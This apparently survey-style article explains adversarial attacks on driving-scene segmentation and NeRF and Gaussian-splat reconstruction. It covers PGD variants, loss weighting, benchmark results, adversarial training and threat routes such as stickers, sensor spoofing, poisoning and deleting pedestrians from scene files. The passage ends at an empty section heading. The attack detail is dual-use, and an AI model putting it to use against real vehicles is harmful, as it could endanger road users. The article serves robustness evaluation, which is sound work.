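# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation and 3D scene reconstruction in autonomous driving

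## Segmentation, 3D reconstruction and adversarial inputs: the background

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image or every point of a laser scan. 3D reconstruction recovers the shape of a scene from photographs or other sensor readings. Automated driving relies on both, mostly through neural networks. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a network's input, computed to make the network err. For example, the network might label a stretch of road as pavement, or place a parked van ten metres too far away, while a person may notice nothing unusual in the same picture.

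Much of the early work on neural networks concerned image classifiers, which give one answer per picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates effective gradient-based attacks on neural networks to 2013, when two groups found them independently. Segmentation and reconstruction came later. They give millions of answers per picture, which complicates both attacking them and judging how bad a given failure is.

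### From pixels to a planned path

Bär, Löhdefink and colleagues (2021), in *The Vulnerability of Semantic Segmentation Networks to Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, describe perception as the first stage of automated driving, on which every later decision depends. Radar, lidar (ranging by laser) and cameras send data to a central computer. The camera frames they worked with measure 1024 by 2048 pixels, about 2.1 million in total, and each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. For each pixel, their segmentation network, ICNet, computes the probability of every class, and the software keeps the most likely one. The output is a mask, an image of the same size that gives each pixel a class instead of a colour. ICNet produced about 26 masks a second on a consumer graphics card, so a car at 50 km/h travels roughly half a metre between masks.

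A segmentation mask doesn't include distances, but several methods can estimate them from camera images. A depth network estimates a distance for each pixel. An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates which are occupied. Online map construction uses the car's sensors to map lanes, road edges and crossings as the car drives.

The planner combines these outputs to choose a path, and a controller turns that path into steering and braking. The labels mark where the car may drive and what kind of thing it has to avoid, since a pedestrian needs more clearance than a kerb. The planner uses depth to calculate how soon the car will reach an obstacle. At 50 km/h, the car reaches a pedestrian 20 metres ahead in 1.4 seconds. If the depth network estimates the distance as 40 metres, the planner calculates 2.9 seconds and may brake too late. The map supplies the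 lane to follow.

The outputs of segmentation and 3D reconstruction overlap. If an attack removes the label "pedestrian" but leaves the occupancy cells filled, a cautious planner can still stop for the obstacle. How much protection this gives depends on the system's design, and testing the segmentation network alone cannot measure it.

Some cars do not have these stages as separate parts. HackerNoon's *Gran Turismo 2026*, a contributor article and so fairly weak evidence, contrasts Waymo's modular pipeline with Tesla's network, which takes in video and outputs steering and pedal commands. The article says Tesla's system still uses occupancy networks to reconstruct the surroundings in 3D from eight cameras. Tesla used the phrase "end-to-end driving network" for version 15 of its driving software in a post of 21 November 2026, reprinted in enikos.gr's *«Καλύτερη και από το GTA 6»* (2026). An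 attack on a published segmentation network is only indirectly relevant to such a car, which takes the same kind of pixels as input but may not produce a class mask for the attack to corrupt.

### Scoring a segmentation

The usual score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class $s$, count the pixels that the network rightly labels $s$ (true positives, TP), those that it wrongly labels $s$ (false positives, FP), and those of class $s$ that it labels as something else (false negatives, FN). Then average over the $N$ classes:

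$$\text{mIoU}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s}\frac{TP(s)}{TP(s)+FP(s)+FN(s)}$$

Suppose an image has 100 pixels: 80 of road, 16 of a car and 4 of a pedestrian. The network labels every pixel correctly except the pedestrian's 4, which it labels as road.

| Class | TP | FP | FN | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 80 | 4 | 0 | 80/84 = 0.95 |
| Car | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16/16 = 1.00 |
| Pedestrian | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0/4 = 0.00 |

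A network can label 96% of pixels correctly and still have a mean intersection over union (mIoU) of 0.65, because mIoU gives the pedestrian class as much weight as the road. This equal weighting makes the measure attractive, but benchmarks usually add up the counts over the whole test set before dividing, so an attack that hides one pedestrian among thousands barely changes the score. An attack that scrambles sky and buildings, however, can ruin the mIoU without affecting anything the planner uses. A fall in mIoU therefore shows that an attack disturbed the network, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the attack is.

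Without an attack, the version of ICNet that Bär and colleagues used has an mIoU of 67.26% on the validation images of Cityscapes, a widely used set of labelled street scenes. They compare attacks by dividing the mIoU under attack by this value.

### Neural radiance fields

Depth and occupancy networks estimate the shape of the scene around the car as it drives. Other methods use many photographs of one place to build a model that can show it from new viewpoints. *NeRF* (Mildenhall, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the neural radiance field, a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour $\mathbf c$ and a density $\sigma$. The density is the chance, per unit of length, that a ray of light stops at that point. Colour can vary with the viewing direction, as it does on a shiny bonnet, but density depends only on position, which pushes the network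 towards a single 3D shape that fits all the photographs.

To render a pixel, the software follows a ray from the camera into the scene, between a near limit $a$ and a far limit $b$. Write $\sigma(t)$ and $\mathbf c(t)$ for the density and colour that the network returns at distance $t$ along the ray. The pixel's colour is then

$$C=\int_a^b T(t)\,\sigma(t)\,\mathbf c(t)\,dt,\qquad T(t)=e^{-\int_a^t\sigma(s)\,ds}$$

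The transmittance $T(t)$ is the probability that the ray reaches $t$ without hitting anything. Tagliasacchi and Mildenhall (2022) point out in *Volume Rendering Digest (for NeRF)* that $T(t)\,\sigma(t)$ is then the probability density for the ray stopping at $t$. The integral is therefore an expected colour, in which each colour along the ray is weighted by the chance that the ray ends there.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum. Cut the ray into pieces of length $\delta_i$ and treat the density as constant within each piece. The chance of stopping in piece $i$, for a ray that reaches it, is $\alpha_i=1-e^{-\sigma_i\delta_i}$, and

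$$C\approx\sum_i T_i\,\alpha_i\,\mathbf c_i,\qquad T_i=\prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$$

Suppose a ray passes through thin mist at 5 metres ($\alpha=0.1$), a car at 20 metres ($\alpha=0.9$) and a wall at 50 metres ($\alpha=1$). The weights are 0.10, 0.81 and 0.09, so the pixel takes most of its colour from the car. *Reference-guided Controllable Inpainting of Neural Radiance Fields* (2023) estimates depth with the same weighted sum, using distances in place of colours. Here the depth is 21.2 metres. If an attacker lowers the car's opacity to 0.3, the weights become 0.10, 0.27 and 0.63. The pixel then takes most of its colour from the wall, and the estimated depth rises to 37.4 metres.

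Training renders pixels, compares them with the photographs and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared difference. Mildenhall and colleagues needed 100,000 to 300,000 such steps for each scene, which took one to two days on a single graphics processor. The procedure uses only the photographs and the camera positions, with no separate record of the scene's true shape, so altering the photographs changes the reconstructed scene.

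Papers usually score the rendered images by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With colours scaled from 0 to 1 it is

$$\text{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\text{mean squared error})$$

so a fall of 10 dB means ten times the squared error. Mildenhall and colleagues reached 31.0 dB on detailed synthetic objects and 26.5 dB on real scenes photographed with a phone. That corresponds to typical errors of about 7 and 12 colour levels out of 255. PSNR measures looks only. On a plain grey road the density could sit somewhat too deep along every ray and the pixels would still come out close to the right grey.

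### Gaussian splatting

Rendering a NeRF is slow because the original version runs its networks 256 times per ray, or about 530 million times for one frame at 1920 by 1080 pixels. *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (Kerbl, Kopanas et al., 2023) keeps the image formula but replaces the network with a list of soft, semi-transparent ellipsoids, one to five million in the scenes tested. In this method, called 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), each ellipsoid has a position, an opacity, a colour that can change with viewing direction, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that sets its size, stretch and tilt. 3DGS stores $\Sigma$ as a rotation $R$ and a scaling $S$, with $\Sigma=RSS^{T}R^{T}$, because adjusting the matrix entries freely could easily produce a matrix that doesn't describe an ellipsoid.

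The renderer projects each ellipsoid onto the image as a flat blurred spot, or splat, sorts the splats by depth, and blends them from front to back:

$$C=\sum_{i}\mathbf c_i\,\alpha_i\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}(1-\alpha_j)$$

This is the same sum as in NeRF, so the example with the mist, the car and the wall still applies. The difference is that $\alpha_i$ is now the Gaussian's stored opacity multiplied by the height of its splat at that pixel. Empty space takes no computation because the list has no entries for it.

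Fitting starts from the sparse cloud of 3D points that camera calibration already produces. The software then repeatedly renders the scene, compares the result with the photographs and adjusts the Gaussians, adding some and occasionally removing others. After 51 minutes of training, Kerbl and colleagues' method matched or slightly beat the image quality of the best NeRF variant of the time, which needed up to 48 hours. Their method rendered at 30 frames per second or more.

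### Fitted to one scene, or ready for any

Even fifty minutes is too long for a car that will have left the street in ten seconds. Feed-forward reconstruction avoids this wait. It trains a network once, on a large collection of scenes, to turn images into Gaussians. The network can then reconstruct a new scene in a single pass, sometimes from only two images. *AdvSplat* (Qiao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a mapping from $N$ images of height $H$ and width $W$, with camera positions if known, to $H\times W\times N$ Gaussians, one for each input pixel.

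Attacks on the two designs work quite differently. When software fits a scene to photographs, the photographs are training data, so altering them is data poisoning, and the damage happens while the software builds the scene. In feed-forward reconstruction, the photographs are inputs to an already trained network, which an attacker can treat much like a segmentation network.

Depth estimation and online map construction run in the car, frame by frame, while NeRF and 3DGS mostly serve engineers offline. *Real2Sim* (2026) describes methods that need dense per-scene optimisation as impractical for real-time driving, and uses Gaussians to build a simulator and produce training data for detectors, trackers and whole driving models. *InstDrive* (2025) chooses 3DGS over NeRF for driving scenes because NeRF is slow and hard to edit. *Unified Sensor Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) and *URL-Sim*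 (2026) also address simulation, and *URL-Sim* includes lidar and moving traffic.

There are exceptions, however. *Reconstruction Matters* (2026) reviews systems that continuously update a Gaussian map while a robot explores, and networks that use Gaussians within the perception stage, between the camera images and a top-down view of the road. Two earlier networks of this second kind use the Gaussians only to carry features, whereas in *Reconstruction Matters* they are meant to reproduce the actual geometry. These are research designs, and none of this work shows that a car on sale uses one. If such a design is used on the road, an attack on its reconstruction will affect the car's live perception.

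Drivers already have something that looks like live reconstruction. Pulse's *Tesla unveils car that looks like a video game* (2026) describes Reality View, a third-person video of the car and its surroundings that the car's computer generates from the outside cameras. Elon Musk called it real-time AI video generation, so it may not contain a NeRF or a Gaussian scene. Tesla presents it as a visualisation that lets the driver see and control what the system plans, so a corrupted view would mainly mislead the driver.

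An attacker can use a printed poster to attack depth estimates and road maps directly. To attack a reconstructed scene that engineers use offline, the attacker needs access to the photographs behind it or to the scene file. Any survey car that passes a poster in the street will record it, but the attacker cannot choose which frames the engineers keep.

### Perturbations, budgets and access

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, computed to make a model make a mistake and usually small enough to go unnoticed. Researchers limit it with a budget ε, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, so a clean image $x$ and an altered image $x'$ must satisfy $\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$. With ε = 8/255, a pixel value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Bär and colleagues show a street scene altered within this budget. The change is mostly invisible, but ICNet's segmentation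 mask for the altered image bears little resemblance to the street.

The perturbation budget is a conventional limit on how visible a change to an image can be, used because it makes attacks comparable. A sticker on a lamp post far exceeds this limit but would look ordinary to passers-by.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which measure how the error would respond to a small change in each pixel value. A black-box attack uses neither. Instead, the attacker can send the model many queries and learn from its outputs. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, distinguish queries that return confidence scores from queries that return only the final class, which give the attacker less information. The attacker can also compute the attack on a model they have and hope that it transfers to the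 target. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical, and justifies white-box attacks as a test against the worst-case adversary. A roadside attacker cannot get class scores from a passing car, so queries suit a hosted service, or a car that the attacker owns and has opened up.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the benchmark. One step of it reads

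$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\left(x_t+\eta\,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x_t,y)\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the loss (the model's error), $\theta$ the weights, $y$ the correct answer, $\eta$ the step size, and $\Pi$ the clipping back into the budget. In order:

1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Run the model and compute the loss. For segmentation this combines the errors of all pixels, and the choice of how to combine them turns out to matter a good deal.
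3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The weights stay fixed.
4. Move every pixel value by $\eta$, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
5. Clip: return any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the edge of the allowed range, and keep all values between 0 and 255.
6. Repeat from step 2, often for some tens of rounds, and perhaps restart from other random points and keep the worst result.

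With ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a pixel value that starts at 120 and increases at every step reaches 128 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 130, but clipping returns it to 128. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) explains why it is weaker: a single step would have the right direction for a linear model, but in a real network the best direction changes along the way.

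The method needs neither classes nor correct labels. No one has the true labels for a frame on the road, but Bär and colleagues note that the attacker can instead push the output away from the model's own prediction on the clean frame. To attack reconstruction, Qiao and colleagues replace the classification loss with a measure of how badly the rendered images match the input images. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer and changes the input in the direction that reduces it.

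To test how well PGD finds the worst case, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on individual images and found that the final losses lay close together. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from small classification problems, handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and they concede that isolated worse cases could exist. For an auditor, a perturbation that works proves that the model fails on that input, and anyone can check it, but a failed search proves very little about whether the model is robust.

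Adversarial training means training a model on correctly labelled attacked inputs. It makes the model more resistant to attack but lowers its accuracy on unattacked inputs, and the protection is incomplete. The best network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way on thumbnail photographs still classified only 46% of them correctly under strong white-box attack.

### Where an attacker can get in

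PGD as described assumes that the attacker can alter a camera frame after it is recorded and before the network reads it, as malicious software on the car's computer could. An attacker with that access might as well send false braking commands, although a doctored image would perhaps be harder to trace. Such attacks are therefore less useful for predicting crime than for showing how little change it takes to break the network when the attacker faces no other obstacle.

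Anyone can attack from the **street** by printing a patch or sticker and placing it where a car will pass. The attacker doesn't need to touch the car but can't control the distance, angle, light or camera's quirks, so the pattern has to work despite all of them. One early case that NIST cites used stickers to make a classifier misread road signs. With the right equipment, aim and timing, an attacker can also target the **sensor** itself, for example by shining light into a camera or sending laser pulses that a lidar unit records as echoes from objects that are not there.

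**Shared data** gives attackers a slower route. Cars may exchange sensor data with one another and with servers, and Bär and colleagues identify this cooperative perception as a weakness that could let altered images reach every car in range. Qiao and colleagues imagine an attacker who uploads perturbed images to the internet, where users download them and get useless reconstructions. Shared data also includes training sets. In NIST's scheme, control of training data enables poisoning attacks, including backdoors, where the model behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input.

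The last point of entry is the **scene file**. A NeRF stores a scene as a few megabytes of network weights, and it is hard to tell which weights represent a given pedestrian. A Gaussian scene is a list of Gaussians with positions. Simulation engineers like the format for this openness, but it also lets anyone with write access delete the Gaussians that form the pedestrian, which removes the pedestrian from every rendered view. Cars on the road don't load these files, so the harm comes through the engineers, who may train a model on the altered scene or approve a driving system that was never tested against the missing pedestrian.

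## Attacks on segmentation computed on recorded camera images

Altering recorded camera frames is a fairly unrealistic way to attack a car, but it is the easiest to study. Researchers need only a published network, stored street scenes and a graphics processor. They can also rerun each other's attacks on the same networks, which matters because several networks looked robust until other researchers tried stronger attacks.

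### Many labels, one perturbation

An attacker has to change one prediction to fool an image classifier. In segmentation, a single perturbation has to change 100,000 or more predictions per image, according to *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models* (Croce, Singh and Hein, 2023). Adjusting the perturbation to mislabel a kerb may push the car beside it back towards the right label.

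Segmentation networks are also harder to attack because they use neighbouring pixels to correct local mistakes, so an attack has to overcome a pixel's surroundings as well as the pixel itself (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works poorly for this if the attacker averages the errors of all pixels. The usual error measure is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, which has no upper limit. Here $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the pixel's true class. Pushing a pixel that is already wrong from $p=0.01$ to $p=0.001$ raises the loss by 2.3 without changing any label. Pushing a correct pixel from 0.9 to 0.45 raises the loss by only 0.7, even though it may be enough to change the predicted class.

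The gradient also gives too much weight to pixels that are already misclassified. For each pixel, the network computes a raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the true class's logit has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the true class's probability. This is 0.1 for a pixel at $p=0.9$ and 0.99 for one at $p=0.01$, so the second pixel, which is already misclassified, contributes about ten times as much as the first, which the attack still has to flip. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022) point out in *SegPGD* that PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the overall size of the loss doesn't matter, and the pixels' relative contributions determine which way each input value moves. When they tracked the loss during attacks, already misclassified pixels supplied most of it.

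### The belief that segmentation was sturdier

Xie and colleagues avoided part of this problem in 2017 with Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), an early attack designed for segmentation and object detection. At each step, DAG updates the perturbation using only the targeted pixels that the network still labels correctly. It stops when the network mislabels every targeted pixel or when it reaches its step limit. Gu and colleagues reported that DAG took more than 100 steps to fool a segmentation network, and perturbations computed on one architecture did not transfer well to others.

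Arnab, Miksik and Torr followed in 2018 with a broad study of segmentation networks and found that perturbations lost much of their effect when the image was rescaled or otherwise transformed. These results encouraged the view that ordinary segmentation networks had some natural resistance, at least to attackers without access to the model. In *TsallisPGD*, Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026) call this view mistaken and attribute it to the attacks of the period, which treated segmentation as per-pixel classification and converged slowly.

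The strength of an attack depends heavily on the number of steps. Gu and colleagues attacked PSPNet, a common segmentation network, on Cityscapes street scenes with ε = 8/255. Its mean intersection over union (mIoU) was 74.0 without an attack. A single gradient step reduced it to 43.8, which could be mistaken for partial robustness, but ten steps reduced it to 1.0.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether perturbations computed on PSPNet transfer to DeepLabv3, another common network. Both had been adversarially trained on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs of people, animals, vehicles and household objects. DeepLabv3's score fell from 75.0 to 12.4. The two networks had the same type of backbone (the part that extracts features from the image) and the same training data, so this was close to a best case for the attacker. Even so, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that segmentation networks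 naturally resist transferred perturbations.

### Choosing which pixels to push

Gu and colleagues' own attack, SegPGD, splits the loss in two. Correctly labelled pixels get the weight $1-\lambda$ and wrongly labelled pixels get $\lambda$, with

$$\lambda(t)=\frac{t-1}{2T}$$

at step $t$ of $T$. In a run of 100 steps, the wrong pixels count for nothing at the first step, have a weight of 0.25 at step 51, and end at 0.495, almost level with the correct ones. DAG corresponds roughly to keeping $\lambda$ at zero throughout. Gu and colleagues found that this works less well, because pixels that the attack ignores can slip back to their correct labels.

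*CosPGD* (2023), by Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, weights pixels on a continuous scale instead of dividing them into correctly and incorrectly classified. As Matyasko and colleagues describe it, each pixel's weight depends on the cosine similarity between the network's original output and its output under attack. A pixel has almost full weight when its output has hardly changed, and loses weight as the two outputs diverge.

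Croce and colleagues change the loss in three ways. Masked cross-entropy leaves out pixels that the network already misclassifies. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of how far the network's probabilities are from the correct answer, has a gradient that approaches zero as a pixel becomes confidently wrong. The third loss targets mIoU, which is hard to attack directly because it depends on the whole test set at once, so Croce and colleagues use an upper bound. A class's intersection over union cannot exceed the share of its pixels that the network labels correctly, because both fractions have the true positives as numerator but only the first includes false positives in its denominator. An attacker can lower that share image by image, by dividing each pixel's masked loss by the number of pixels its class has in the training images. This gives pixels of rare classes, such as pedestrians,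 more weight than road pixels.

Croce and colleagues' evaluation suite, the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), runs an attack with each of the three losses for 300 steps. Each run starts with twice the allowed perturbation budget, reduces it to one and a half times, and finishes at the allowed budget. Croce and colleagues found that this worked better than extra steps or restarts. SEA then takes the worst result for each image. Because mIoU is computed from totals over the whole test set, changing the result chosen for one image affects those totals, so SEA searches for a combination of results that gives a low mIoU.

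TsallisPGD, the newest of these attacks, puts the choice of pixels under a single dial, $q$. Its loss for a pixel is

$$L_q(p)=\frac{1-p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

which becomes ordinary cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 1. Differentiating gives $-p^{-q}$, whereas cross-entropy gives $-1/p$. The new gradient is therefore the old one multiplied by $p^{1-q}$.

Take $q=-1$, so that the weight is $p^2$. A correct pixel at $p=0.9$ gets a weight of 0.81, and a wrong pixel at $p=0.01$ gets 0.0001. Multiplying by the cross-entropy pulls of 0.1 and 0.99 gives 0.081 and 0.0001. Under cross-entropy the wrong pixel pulled ten times as hard as the correct one. Now the correct pixel pulls about 800 times as hard as the wrong one. The same calculation for the other losses shows how differently they divide the effort:

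| Loss | Pull of a correct pixel, p = 0.9 | Pull of a wrong pixel, p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| SegPGD, first step | 0.100 | 0 |
| SegPGD, last of 100 steps | 0.051 | 0.490 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0.100 | 0 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.034 | 0.023 |
| Tsallis, q = −1 | 0.081 | 0.0001 |

Matyasko and colleagues use a lower bound on the gradient to estimate that it is largest at $p=(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.67 for $q=-1$. They tried six fixed values of $q$ and found that the best one depended on the dataset, the network, the budget and even the score. TsallisPGD therefore increases $q$ steadily from −2 to 1 during the attack, which moves the estimated peak from $p=0.75$ to zero. They chose this schedule from six candidates using separate validation images and did not change it afterwards.

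Attacks differ in which pixels they target first. *Uncertainty-weighted Loss Functions for Improved Adversarial Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (Maag and Fischer, 2023) gives the most weight to pixels the network is unsure about, since these are the easiest to flip, and ignores any pixel the network already misclassifies with at least 75% confidence. EroSeg, by Song and colleagues, also starts with uncertain pixels. It first targets correctly classified pixels where the network's confidence is below 0.8, then raises the threshold to include more confident ones. Its formula raises the threshold to 0.98 by the third step, so EroSeg differs less from TsallisPGD than its starting point suggests. Song and colleagues report that EroSeg beats PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD on Pascal VOC, but neither they nor Matyasko and colleagues test the other's attack.

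### Results on street scenes

Matyasko and colleagues gave every attack the same conditions, so that only the loss differed: 300 steps, one random start, automatic choice of step size and SEA's shrinking budget. They scored the central crop of each image. On Cityscapes they attacked PSPNet after ordinary training, and again after DDC-AT, an early form of adversarial training for segmentation. Without an attack, the two versions have an mIoU of 68.6 and 64.7. Under attack they score:

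| Training | ε | Plain cross-entropy | CosPGD | Masked cross-entropy | TsallisPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25/255 | 12.9 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.6 |
| Ordinary | 0.5/255 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DDC-AT | 0.25/255 | 34.9 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| DDC-AT | 0.5/255 | 20.0 | 14.0 | 13.9 | 14.1 |
| DDC-AT | 1/255 | 6.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

Changing pixel values by a quarter of one colour level is enough to ruin the ordinary network's segmentation, and a change of one full level does nearly the same to the hardened network's. For comparison, Bär and colleagues allowed changes of up to eight levels (8/255) in their mostly invisible attack.

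On these street scenes, masked cross-entropy matches or beats TsallisPGD in every row, and CosPGD beats it on the DDC-AT network at all three budgets. The claim that TsallisPGD is the strongest attack is based on its average rank over 21 combinations of dataset, network and budget. It ranks first for both pixel accuracy and mIoU, mostly because of its results on Pascal VOC and ADE20K (a varied set of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes). For an auditor, the ranking matters less than the gap between plain cross-entropy and the other attacks. Even that gap understates how weak a test plain cross-entropy is, since combining several fixed values of $q$ took the DDC-AT network down to 1.1 at ε = 1/255, lower than any single attack in the table.

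Newer designs do little better than PSPNet. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) tests 76 trained segmentation models, including transformer-based ones, against PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD with 20 steps each. At ε = 8/255, almost all of them failed completely, so the benchmark could not use this budget to rank them. Some large models held up better when the attack limited the total size of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. Robustness to this second kind of attack correlated only weakly with robustness to fog, blur and sensor noise, so a network that copes with bad weather may still be easy to attack.

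### Adversarial training and its price

Adversarial training is the obvious defense, and for a while it seemed to have little downside. DDC-AT, introduced by Xu, Zhao and Jia in 2021, sorts pixels into groups during training, adds network branches to handle them, and fills half of each training batch with attacked images. The resulting models appeared robust and were almost as accurate on clean images as normally trained models.

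Later tests on Cityscapes, all using the same released PSPNet version and ε = 8/255, gave different results from the earlier ones. Gu and colleagues measured an mIoU of 24.4 after ten steps of PGD and 13.0 after 100. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) ran ten attacks, including SEA's losses, DAG and two of their own, on every image and kept the most damaging result for each, which gave an mIoU of 0.01.

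Gu and colleagues had trained a PSPNet on half clean and half attacked images, using seven steps of SegPGD to make the attacked ones. They reported a score of 70.2 on clean Cityscapes images, against 74.0 for an ordinary network, and 23.1 under 100 steps of PGD. The trained network was not public, so Halmosi and colleagues trained new ones with Gu and colleagues' code. The new networks' scores also fell to about zero under attack. Halmosi and colleagues found the same collapse in every model trained on half clean and half attacked images, which makes a difference in training a less likely explanation for the gap from Gu and colleagues' result, though still a possible one.

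They had already suspected this from the scores on clean images. In image classification, making a network more robust normally lowers its accuracy, so a segmentation network that gains robustness with almost no loss of accuracy warrants closer examination.

Models trained with PIR-AT, Croce and colleagues' method, are much more robust. Training against an attack of $k$ steps takes $k+1$ times as much computation per round, so they start from the backbone of an image classifier that is already robust. In one comparison on Pascal VOC, with two attack steps and 50 passes through the data, the model trained from an ordinary backbone scored 0.1 mIoU under attack at ε = 4/255, while the one trained from a robust backbone scored 60.8. Training from the ordinary backbone took 300 passes to reach a similar score.

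The best-known PIR-AT model, trained with five attack steps, scores 75.2 on clean Pascal VOC images, compared with 77.2 for an ordinary network of the same design. At ε = 8/255, TsallisPGD lowers the PIR-AT model's score to 39.0, and SEA, which combines three attacks, lowers it to 34.6. Keeping about half the score is a real improvement on zero, especially as the training used only 4/255. At 12/255, however, SEA lowers the score to 5.5.

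Croce and colleagues' claim that these gains hardly reduce clean performance holds on Pascal VOC, which has 20 object classes, but not on ADE20K. Their robust model scores 31.7 on clean ADE20K images, compared with 41.1 for an ordinary model, and SEA lowers the robust model's score to 4.9 at 8/255.

Halmosi and colleagues also computed mIoU for each image separately and then averaged the results, which gives small objects more influence than the usual calculation over the whole test set. By this measure, PIR-AT models are vulnerable too. They seem to trade robustness on small objects for robustness on large ones, which is a particular problem for driving because distant pedestrians appear small in the image.

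### Is there a robust network for driving scenes?

PIR-AT's published models are for Pascal VOC and ADE20K, so they don't answer this. The best evidence for street scenes comes from Halmosi and colleagues, who trained PSPNet and DeepLabv3 on Cityscapes using attacked images only. Their results for PSPNet at ε = 8/255, under all ten attacks, are:

| Training | mIoU, clean | mIoU, attacked | Pixel accuracy, clean | Pixel accuracy, attacked |
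|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.3 | 0.0 | 93.1% | 0.0% |
| DDC-AT | 63.9 | 0.0 | 92.8% | 0.0% |
| SegPGD, half attacked images | 59.7 | 0.0 | 91.8% | 0.0% |
| PGD, all attacked images | 32.7 | 16.4 | 83.8% | 51.5% |
| SegPGD, all attacked images | 31.2 | 20.3 | 83.3% | 69.8% |

Only the networks in the last two rows show some robustness, and they lose half their mIoU on clean images. Their clean pixel accuracy drops by only about ten points, so they probably still recognise road, buildings and sky but mostly fail to recognise the smaller and rarer classes. That loss is too large to accept in a car as protection against an attack that may never happen.

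Gu and colleagues and Song and colleagues argue that using stronger attacks during training produces more robust networks, but Croce and colleagues tried their sharper losses in training and saw no improvement over plain cross-entropy. In the last two rows, SegPGD beats PGD by a wide margin, so whether stronger attacks help may depend on the dataset or the architecture.

EroSeg-AT, from January 2026, is the newest candidate. Song and colleagues use EroSeg to make the training images, and report for Cityscapes:

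| Network and training | mIoU, clean | mIoU, 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, ordinary | 59.2 | 2.8 |
| PSPNet, EroSeg-AT with 3 steps | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| PSPNet, EroSeg-AT with 7 steps | 51.6 | 21.4 |
| DeepLabv3, ordinary | 60.1 | 1.5 |
| DeepLabv3, EroSeg-AT with 3 steps | 53.4 | 21.0 |
| DeepLabv3, EroSeg-AT with 7 steps | 50.9 | 25.4 |

Taken at face value, this is about as robust as Halmosi and colleagues' best networks, with a much smaller loss of clean accuracy. But there are good reasons to doubt the result, because Song and colleagues tested robustness with at most 20 steps of PGD and did not use SEA. One of Gu and colleagues' adversarially trained PSPNets scored a respectable 17.3 after 20 steps but only 4.0 after 100. EroSeg-AT also trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images, which left networks with no robustness in Halmosi and colleagues' tests. Running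 SEA on Song and colleagues' networks would settle the question and take fairly little compute.

None of this work contains a strongly robust segmentation network for driving scenes, though a carmaker might have one that it has not published. A supplier who claims a robust network with nearly normal accuracy on unattacked images should expect to be asked which attacks it survived and how many steps each attack ran.

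### What control over the pixels leaves out

All these attacks directly change the array of numbers given to the network, so Yan and Yin list PGD as a white-box attack that does not work physically. Saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would also erase the smallest changes, because the file stores only whole colour levels and a change of a quarter of a level is rounded away. The fall from 68.6 to 5.6 at ε = 0.25/255 therefore measures the network's sensitivity, not the effect of an image that an attacker could send to a car.

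Time is another obstacle. A 300-step attack needs at least 300 runs of the network for every frame, plus the gradient calculations. Even with ICNet, a fast network that Bär and colleagues tested at 26 masks a second, the forward runs alone would take 11.5 seconds. By then, a car at 50 km/h would have travelled 160 metres and the scene would be different. An attacker could avoid this delay by preparing one universal pattern in advance, but such a pattern is harder to find. Memory is also a constraint, and Maag and Fischer halved the height and width of their Cityscapes images to fit the calculation on their hardware.

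Most of these attacks also need the correct labels, a limitation that *CosPGD* notes for white-box attacks in general. An attacker without the labels can instead push the network towards a chosen wrong output. Croce and colleagues do this on an ADE20K image with ε = 2/255, causing an ordinary network to label almost the whole image as grass or sky.

Software that compares one mask with the next, or with lidar, could detect an attack like that because the street would suddenly be labelled as lawn. Halmosi and colleagues caution that detectors are useful but not a firm defence, because an attacker who knows about them can fool several models or tasks at once. An attack that removes only one thing from the mask is more worrying. Maag and Fischer describe an older method that removes a chosen class, such as pedestrians, and leaves the rest of the segmentation unchanged. Such an attack would rank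 near the bottom in the benchmarks above because it changes so few pixels in the mask.

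## Attacks on networks that reconstruct a scene in one pass

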